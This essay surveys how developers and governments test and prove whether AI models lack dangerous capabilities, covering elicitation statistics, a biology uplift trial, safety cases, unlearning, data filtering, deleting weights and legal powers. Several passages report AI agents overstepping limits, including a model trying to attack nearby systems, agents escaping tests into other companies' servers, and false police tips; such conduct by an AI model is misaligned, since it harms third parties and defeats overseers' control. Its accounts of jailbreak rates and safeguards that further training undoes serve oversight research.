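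In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up unless it comes with an account of the elicitation. They audited more than 18,000 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 21 per cent of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, disclosed whether that feature was on. On an index of general ability, the median paper tested models that trailed the best one available at the time by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Yet roughly half the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

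Small shortfalls in a test can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor give an example in which nine aspects of the set-up each bring out 90 per cent of what the model could do. If the effects multiply, the test shows only 39 per cent of the model's ability. They warn that real shortfalls interact and can partly offset one another. They did not rerun any of the studies, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would become successes with a better model or set-up. Still, a government that wanted to know what AI cannot do would learn little from most of this literature.

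Models may perform differently in tests than in real use, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose that the elicitation is as good as it can be, and that each attempt at a harmful task succeeds with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a run of n failures would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

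(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If a model fails 300 times out of 300, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At a success rate of p, a person who makes m attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1 per cent, someone who makes 500 attempts, 200 more than the testers did, has a better than 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

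| Testers' attempts, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

To be confident that an attacker's chance of success is at most 5 per cent, testers need to see the model fail about 58 times for every attempt the attacker will make. This is feasible for a short question that a computer can mark, but not for an intrusion that takes the model a day to attempt and an expert another day to assess. The right-hand column also assumes that attempts take little time and effort and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. That is often true of hacking, where an exploit either runs or doesn't, but much less true of biology, where one attempt can take weeks.

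Real attempts, however, are not independent. Testers on the same team tend to use the same tools and similar prompts, so they tend to fail together. Suppose there are 100 ways of approaching a task, of which one always works and the other 99 never do. Testers who try ten of them, 30 times each, have a 90 per cent chance of missing the one that works and recording 300 failures. Those 300 attempts amount to only ten independent observations, and ten failures could still occur if about a quarter of all approaches worked.

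Attackers' attempts are not independent either. Attackers learn from their mistakes and from one another, and once someone publishes an approach that works, others can succeed on their first try. But repeating a bad approach 500 times will not make it work. Testers therefore gain more from a new approach, or a colleague with different skills, than from another hundred repeats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the results of red-teaming (having a group play the attacker) can depend on who is in the group and what tools they give the model. It adds that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. As with clean inspections in Iraq, failing to find a capability is weak evidence that it is absent if the test would probably have missed it anyway.

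### A trial with 153 novices

No automated test can directly measure whether a model helps a person do laboratory work, which is an important question for biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomised trial on this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to produce carried a harmless fluorescent marker.

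The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what they could contribute unfiltered. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four did so with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent). Because so few finished, Hong and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results from all five tasks.

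| What they compared | Success with AI, as a multiple of success without it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing all three core tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing all three core tasks, from the pooled analysis | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, from the pooled analysis | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The last row means that AI probably made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large average effect. If the models of mid-2025 had made ordinary novices five times as likely to succeed at such tasks, the trial would almost certainly have shown it.

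The trial is poor evidence against a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. The real rates were so low that, if AI had doubled the odds of finishing (raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent), a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There were also signs that AI helped somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance.

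The participants were not expert at using the models either. They had four hours of general training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. Hong and colleagues accept that more experienced users might do better, and warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. In other respects the trial was easier than reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials themselves.

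The average result is also weak evidence about exceptional users, and an attack needs only one capable person to succeed. A model could be very useful to a trained biologist while barely helping a beginner, and the trial included no trained biologists.

The trial's largest limitation is its date. The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end. Developers had released stronger models by the time the results appeared in February 2026, and they have released many more since. The results give a rough upper limit on how much the 2025 models helped novices, but not on how much their successors could help.

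The trial also shows that tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. The same generation of models had outscored experts on written biology tests, yet gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this mismatch between test performance and real-world effects the "evaluation gap" and gives three main reasons for it. First, many tests do not measure the skill they are meant to measure, since a model can sometimes pick the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. Second, test scores do not reliably predict what happens when real people use a model. Third, nobody can foresee every way a model might fail or every use people will find for it. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, an easy written test can make it look more dangerous, and a tester may not know which error is larger.

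More trials would help, but they are slow. This one took eight weeks in the laboratory and about six more months to publish, while the leading developers release new models every few weeks or months. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that studies with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon, and that developers often do too little to investigate how much their models directly improve people's abilities, including in hacking.

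### Arguing that a model is unable

No single test can establish whether a model lacks a dangerous capability, so some researchers want developers to combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces this method to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in question even if all its safeguards were switched off.

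*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) included a short sketch of such an argument. A month later, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked one out in detail for hacking. Their template has three main steps:

1. The developer identifies the easiest ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm. In their example, someone with no technical expertise uses it to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure.
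2. It chooses safe exercises that require the same skills. Here these are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The developer also sets a score that would be worrying, based on how well people with different levels of training do without the model.
3. It tests the model, both as an assistant to a person and working by itself, and shows that the results stay below that score despite thorough elicitation.

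The first step saves a great deal of work because, Goemans and colleagues reason, a model that cannot help with the easiest attacks is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. That inference is less safe for AI than it would be for most people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models can do some difficult tasks while failing at simpler ones. A developer should therefore test at least some of the harder attacks too.

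Goemans and colleagues list many other ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. A developer under commercial pressure may choose exercises its model is bad at. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may not know to test for them. A hostile state might train the model further on its own data about software flaws, making the model better at hacking than it was in any test. No one can test in advance for a completely new type of attack. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and on a plan to take the model offline, which would not work if the model's weights had been published.

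They suggest partial remedies, such as having outsiders review the choice of exercises and setting the score that counts as worrying low enough to leave a safety margin. For elicitation, they recommend that testers keep improving the prompts and tools, and train the model on examples of the task, until further effort brings little gain.

The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues propose giving each a probability instead. This would make some arguments look much weaker. Suppose a case depends on six claims, including that the exercises resemble real attacks and that the elicitation was thorough. If each claim is 95 per cent likely to be true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six are true is only about 74 per cent. The model might still be harmless if one of them is false, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

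They also admit that they cannot say when a developer has considered enough kinds of attack, and call this perhaps the core challenge for safety cases. Inspectors in Iraq and Syria had the same problem with completeness.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers mostly relied on inability arguments, openly or implicitly, to show that their models were safe. Such arguments became harder to sustain in 2025, when several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Developers still make inability arguments about more extreme capabilities, though not always under that name. For example, OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" but not "Critical" for hacking, which amounts to claiming that the model could not do what OpenAI's definition of Critical describes.

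### When a developer "cannot rule out" a danger

A developer that cannot convincingly show that its model lacks a dangerous capability can treat the model as dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a model counts as Critical for hacking if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

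After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It announced the decision the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Although it had not established that Astra was Critical, OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored every use of it as an agent and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. It also promised to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

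Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) replaced the doubt with evidence that the capability was present. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public only that summer, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

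OpenAI ran the V8 test with the access it plans to give security defenders rather than under the public version's restrictions, which is the right choice for measuring a capability. A single working exploit is strong evidence that a model has a capability, and no number of failures could show as strongly that it lacks one. But the definition refers to "many" protected systems, and the examples OpenAI published in September cover only a few, so the finding still involved some judgment. The evidence also came from OpenAI itself. A company has less reason to exaggerate a danger that will delay its product than to play one down, though it may gain some publicity from having the most formidable model.

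Like Loveless's defence of the June order, the case for acting on doubt is that needless precautions do much less harm than a missed danger. If missing the danger would be a hundred times as harmful as taking needless precautions, even a developer that is 95 per cent sure its model is harmless should take them. Waiting for proof would have been especially risky with Astra, because OpenAI was already using the model internally while it gathered the evidence.

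Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any capable model, because no test can exclude a capability completely. OpenAI must have had some idea of how strong the evidence of danger has to be, but its August announcement mentions only "strong enough performance", without a score or a probability. The developer therefore has considerable discretion over when the rule applies, and it also decides when its precautions are sufficient. On 1 September OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it released the model two days later (*Safety overview*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision about acceptable risk before a release.

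A developer that concedes its model is dangerous no longer has to prove the model harmless, but it does have to show that the safeguards work. Anthropic and the US government argued in June about whether the safeguards on Fable 5 worked, since nobody disputed that the underlying model was skilled at hacking. Showing that safeguards work also means showing that something will not happen, so the same statistics apply as in showing that a model lacks a capability.

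On OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, someone who made ten would get at least one past Astra's own refusals 59 per cent of the time. OpenAI designed the filters and monitoring around the model to stop such a person, and they might still do so. When OpenAI tested whether the models would attack nearby systems instead of solving a very hard assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. The strength of Astra's result depends on the number of tests, because even 100 without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

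## Removing a capability or deleting a model, and checking that it is gone

Astra's refusals and filters don't remove its hacking ability, so someone who steals the model or finds a better jailbreak could still use it. A government that wants the ability gone can press the developer to remove it from the existing model, train a replacement without the dangerous material, or delete the model.

| Remedy | What remains | Main cost | What an outsider could check |
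|---|---|---|---|
| Block dangerous requests | The whole capability | Refusals of harmless requests | Whether dangerous requests get through |
| Unlearning | Often most of the knowledge, which the model no longer uses | Some extra training and some damage to related knowledge | Whether the knowledge returns after further training, given access to the weights |
| Train a new model without the dangerous material | Whatever the filter missed, and the old model until someone deletes it | A complete new training run | The training data and the filter, plus the same test on the weights |
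| Delete the weights | Any other copy, and the data and know-how to train again | The product | The erasure of the copies the developer produces |

Blocking is the quickest remedy and the easiest to reverse. Anthropic settled the dispute over Fable 5 this way, by adding a classifier. Anyone with an account can test a block, as reporters did with Grok. The other remedies change or destroy the weights, which most leading developers do not release.

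### Whether unlearning removes knowledge or hides it

Unlearning means training a finished model further so that it loses particular knowledge or skills. It takes far less computation than training a new model, but it is hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has just stopped using it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949 instead, and the training text had said so, a model that had truly forgotten the date would have ended up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, if Y is the answer and U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, the two share no information:

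I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Nobody can directly measure whether a model still holds hidden knowledge, so Deeb and Roger built a test that can detect it. They made a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) unlearn sets of facts, such as the years of historical events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of those facts and tested it on the rest. Learning some of the facts was almost no help in working out the others, so a model that did well on the held-back questions must still have had the answers in its weights.

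Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods: making the model less likely to produce the text it was meant to forget, scrambling its internal response to that text, and training it on wrong answers. For facts from the model's original training, the retrained models scored at least 88 per cent as well as the original model did after the same retraining, counting only versions that had lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy on other material. Even when Deeb and Roger scrambled the model so heavily that its accuracy on other material fell to 25 per cent, it could still recover most of the forgotten dates.

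The 88 per cent figure slightly overstates how much knowledge the retrained model recovered, because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If the original model answers 75 of 100 four-option questions correctly, a retrained model with 88 per cent of that score answers 66 correctly. Guessing alone would get 25, so the retrained model has recovered 41 of the original's 50 points above chance, or 82 per cent.

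Unlearning worked much better on invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly beforehand. On these, two of the three methods kept the recovered score below 35 per cent of the original. A developer could make unlearning look effective by demonstrating it on recently added facts, so a regulator should ask for a test on knowledge from the original training.

Failing this test shows that a model still has the knowledge, but a model might also pass without having lost it. Deeb and Roger point out that each fact could be hidden in a different part of the model's weights, so that recovering some would not expose the others. The test also does not work for skills such as coding, because they can't be divided into independent facts. Hacking, the capability that worried US officials in June, is largely such a skill.

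Papers from 2026 still report the same weakness. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes current unlearning techniques as fragile. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* attributes the weakness to models learning to suppress the target knowledge instead of erasing it, and reports that its own method does better than earlier ones.

### Leaving the material out of training

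Knowledge that a model never learned cannot remain hidden in it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They removed documents containing at least two terms from a list they compiled from papers on risky biology. Their strictest filter discarded about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version used a small AI classifier to recheck suspicious documents, which added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

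They measured the results with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46 per cent on the standard set by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions, with no apparent loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

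O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models resisted through 10,000 rounds of further training on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Those safeguards, unlike the filtering, also wore off when the researchers trained the models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, which suggests that a harmless update could undo them by accident.

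Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one wrote incorrectly that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Filtering also slightly reduced performance in biology, the nearest subject the researchers wanted to keep.

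In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered out medical documents, but also periodically used some of them during training to push the model away from medicine. To test how well this lasted, they measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113-million-parameter model | Tokens needed, 1-billion-parameter model |
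|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning by scrambling | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing medicine during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, suppression during training made the knowledge about 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, while unlearning after training made it only about 1.5 times as hard. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model, so size may not explain all of the increase. Every model eventually regained the knowledge, and even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 per cent of the largest model's training data.

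These numbers look much worse for filtering than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably mainly because the two experiments measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical text partly by picking up the style and vocabulary of medical papers, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which would matter more to a government. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of their models' training data, and they concede that anyone able to run 100 rounds of further training could probably run thousands more. They think finding good training material may be the greater obstacle, since collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help.

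Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it did about as well as an unfiltered one. This matters less if the user could have found and understood the passage unaided. A developer that keeps its weights private could even use this to offer the missing material only to vetted users.

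It is unclear how far these results apply to hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Hacking probably falls in between, because it draws on specific knowledge of software flaws and on general programming skill, which a developer would not want to remove.

The main drawback for a government making a demand is time, because although the filter costs little, the developer has to repeat the whole training run. Filtering is therefore a more realistic condition for the next model than for one already in use. An outsider would need to see the training data and the filter to check the filtering. In 2025 several leading developers said that they filtered their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it had removed or how well the filter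 had worked.

### Orders to destroy algorithms

The FTC has been ordering companies to destroy algorithms since 2019. It based these orders on how the companies obtained or used personal data, not on any danger of catastrophe.

| Company and year | Ground | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, 2019 | Deceived Facebook users about the personal data an app was collecting | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it |
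| Everalbum, a photo-storage company, 2021 | Misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after they closed their accounts | Those photos, face data from users who had not consented, and models built with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, its diet app for children, 2022 | Collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data, and any algorithms built with it |
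| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, 2023 | Used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, which led staff to accuse innocent shoppers | The images, and any models or algorithms built with them |

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models. Rite Aid had 45 days, and also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them. Rite Aid could not use facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The order against Cambridge Analytica had little practical effect on the company, which had already filed for bankruptcy.

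The FTC relied mainly on written statements from Everalbum and Rite Aid, made under penalty of perjury, that they had deleted everything. It could also ask for records and interview staff, but the orders did not require an independent expert to watch the deletion or look for other copies.

A sworn statement may be enough to show that a photo app company has deleted a facial recognition model, because the company has little use for an old model it cannot sell, and an employee who knows of a hidden copy can report it. A developer may have more reason to keep a leading AI model, which may have cost a fortune to train, and a government that thinks the model vital to national security might want to keep a copy even if it had promised not to.

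The FTC's orders also made it clearer which models had to be deleted. They covered any model built even partly with the data. A company can look up which models it trained on which photos, but it has no similar record of which models can hack. An order to delete one dangerous model would have to specify whether it covered later versions, or smaller models that the developer had trained on that model's answers.

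### Copies and open weights

South Africa could account for its bomb uranium because nobody can duplicate uranium, but anyone with access to a model file can copy it and leave the original unchanged. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors could watch a company erase every copy it showed them and still not know whether someone had kept another.

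Even an honest company may have trouble finding every copy of a model's weights, which will be on many servers, in backups and perhaps with a cloud provider. Suppose there are 200 copies, and the company has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding and erasing each one. The chance that it erases them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. In practice, the outcomes would not be independent, because a central record would help the company find many copies at once, and a mistake in that record could make it miss many.

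Logs can help inspectors check that a model is gone, if the company started keeping them before anyone demanded deletion. They might show every transfer of the weights since training, and inspectors could compare this record with the copies they found. But a log cannot record a transfer that bypassed the logging system, and the company usually controls the log as well as the weights.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer even list the copies. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, says there is no way to roll back all copies of a downloaded model. A government can stop new downloads from a website by ordering it to remove the files, but the government cannot remove copies from private computers abroad. People who have those copies can retrain them or remove their safeguards.

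Open models also limit what a government gains by having a closed one withdrawn. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates from 2024 that open models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months. If the gap is still about that long, forcing a company to delete a closed model may delay public access to the capability by no more than a year. That delay could still be useful, for example if defenders use it to fix the flaws the model can exploit.

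### What states could learn from chips and data centres

Several researchers have proposed ways for rival states to check that each is keeping an agreement to limit AI. The proposals focus on large training runs, which are much harder to hide than a file because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check whether a state is complying with such an agreement. A state could use some without its rival's consent, such as detecting a data centre's heat by satellite or tracking chip imports through customs records. Others require the rival's consent, such as inspecting data centres and chip factories. The rest require new hardware, such as chips that report their location. Each method has a weakness. For example, a state could hide a data centre underground,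 put it inside a power station to disguise how much electricity it uses, or make its own chips so that they never pass through customs.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the checks might be combined. Inspectors would first count the chips in data centres and install cameras to make sure they stay there. Each data centre would keep a record of the work its chips had done, and inspectors would rerun some of the jobs to check the record. The aim is to show that too little unexplained computing time remains for a banned training run.

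For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of that, about 1.1 million chip-hours remain unexplained, too few for a banned training run that needs 5 million. But five such data centres would together have 5.4 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for the banned run if a state could spread it across all of them. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of distributed training to improve, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres.

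One way to prevent it is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only a little text. With slow enough connections, a data centre could keep serving customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing technology and does not require inspectors to see any code.

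Baker (2023) makes the historical case for such a system in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He found no known major failure in the strongest widely used systems for checking compliance with nuclear treaties, whereas weaker, earlier versions had repeatedly missed undeclared sites. He concludes that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips could be about as hard as tasks states have already managed. The record is encouraging but thin, because it includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody can count the attempts that went undetected. The strongest systems also developed from weaker ones over years, so Baker recommends starting with a limited system for AI before anyone urgently needs it.

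These methods would reveal very little about a stored copy of a model, because a file on a drive uses no chips. Running the copy does use chips, but not many. If it needs 16, running it day and night for 90 days uses about 35,000 chip-hours, or 0.16 per cent of the total in the example above, which is well within the unexplained 5 per cent. Slower connections would not help either, because they are meant to let chips go on running finished models.

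Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring every running copy of a model is difficult. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. If this worked, inspectors could be reasonably confident in a later deletion because they would know where every copy had been. But the security must be in place from the start of training, so this approach could not settle doubts about existing models.

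States might also want to test each other's models, such as to confirm that a model no longer has a capability. Some chips can run software in a sealed area, where neither side can see the other's secrets and both can confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attack by a determined government. The method also would not show whether the state had kept an older version of the model.

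In 2024, most of these mechanisms still needed years of development, though the researchers argue that physical inspections could often replace missing technology. Inspections last only as long as the inspected state allows them. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recount how Russia halted inspections under New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but each then found it harder to confirm that the other was doing so. A state that left an AI agreement could put a banned model back into use almost immediately if it had kept a copy, whereas a state that had given up its centrifuges would first have to build new ones.

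## Legal powers to order disclosure or a halt

A government that can confirm a model's deletion still needs the legal power to order it. In June the US Commerce Department used export law to force two models offline. LawAI criticised this as a heavy-handed use of powers designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company, and argued that Congress should legislate. The EU already has a law written for AI models, but as of early December 2026 Congress had passed none of several competing US proposals.

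A company deciding how open to be with officials would want to know whether disclosing early protects it, what proof will satisfy the officials, and when an order under such a power would end. Anthropic got poor answers to all three from the June order, even though it had cooperated with government testing before the release.

### What the EU can order

The AI Act gives the European Commission increasingly severe powers over developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can first request information under Article 91. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, a deadline and the possible fines, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92.

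Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A structured dialogue usually comes first, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said, when asked about OpenAI's agents, that officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

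A recall is the harshest of these powers and has the vaguest test, since Article 93 requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". By contrast, for the Commission to demand risk reduction, its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

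The Act's text partly supports both sides in the dispute between lawyers and the Commission over agents that escape during a test. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that breaks into another company's servers is acting in the real world. However, the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

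Even if the Commission is right, the orders in Article 93 are poorly suited to a model that its developer has never released, because officials cannot withdraw or recall it. They could pressure the developer through its other products, but the Act gives them no obvious way to stop an internal test or training run.

### Two White House measures

On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy on advanced AI, told all AI companies to report safety incidents without delay, repair the damage and work with those affected. According to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), the announcement followed Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department during testing, and Philadelphia police said that a model had sent them a false murder tip.

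Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force also set a 31 December deadline for leading developers to hire external safety auditors.

Neither measure is likely to be legally binding. AiSeek calls the reporting requirement binding, but it cites no statute and says the administration has specified no penalty or enforcement process. A White House body cannot fine a private company on its own authority, so it needs an agency to use a power that Congress has granted. President Trump's executive order of 2 June does not provide a legal basis for any approval scheme, because it explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

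A reporting duty could rest on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the act to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Accounts of the October announcement don't suggest that the force invoked the act.

Later descriptions of federal policy also point to pressure without legal force. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview from late November, describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary. On 2 December, *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summed up the previous eleven weeks as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The auditor deadline probably follows from the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord included an external auditor but was voluntary.

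A company might obey even without a formal order, having seen in June what the government could do with export law. It would then have no order to challenge, and the public can be left uninformed. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit watchdog has sued the administration for information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced models.

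The strongest legal duties in the United States come from state laws. Tam lists a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

| | EU AI Act | US reporting requirement, 9 October | US auditor deadline, 31 December |
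|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The European Commission and its AI Office | The White House force | The White House force |
| Trigger | Doubts about compliance, or a systemic risk | A safety incident | The date |
| What they may order | Answers, access to the model, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Disclosure, repairs and cooperation with those affected | Hiring an external auditor |
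| Evidence needed | A "serious and substantiated concern" for risk reduction; less specific for a recall | None specified | None |
| Appeal | The EU's courts | None reported | None reported |
| What ends it | Binding commitments can close a case; a restriction has no fixed expiry | Reporting and repair, presumably | Hiring the auditor |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None specified | None reported |

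### An official's order or a judge's

A report from California's Government Operations Agency, dated 16 November, proposes letting state officials halt an AI model immediately if they have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, says the order would apply while a court reviewed it, and the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what had happened. The proposal has no legal force unless the legislature adopts it.

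In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 15 October, Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators report serious risks to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause the model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*, reports that the court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company or its further development. OpenAI sent recommendations five days later that supported shutdown controls but not court orders to block models.

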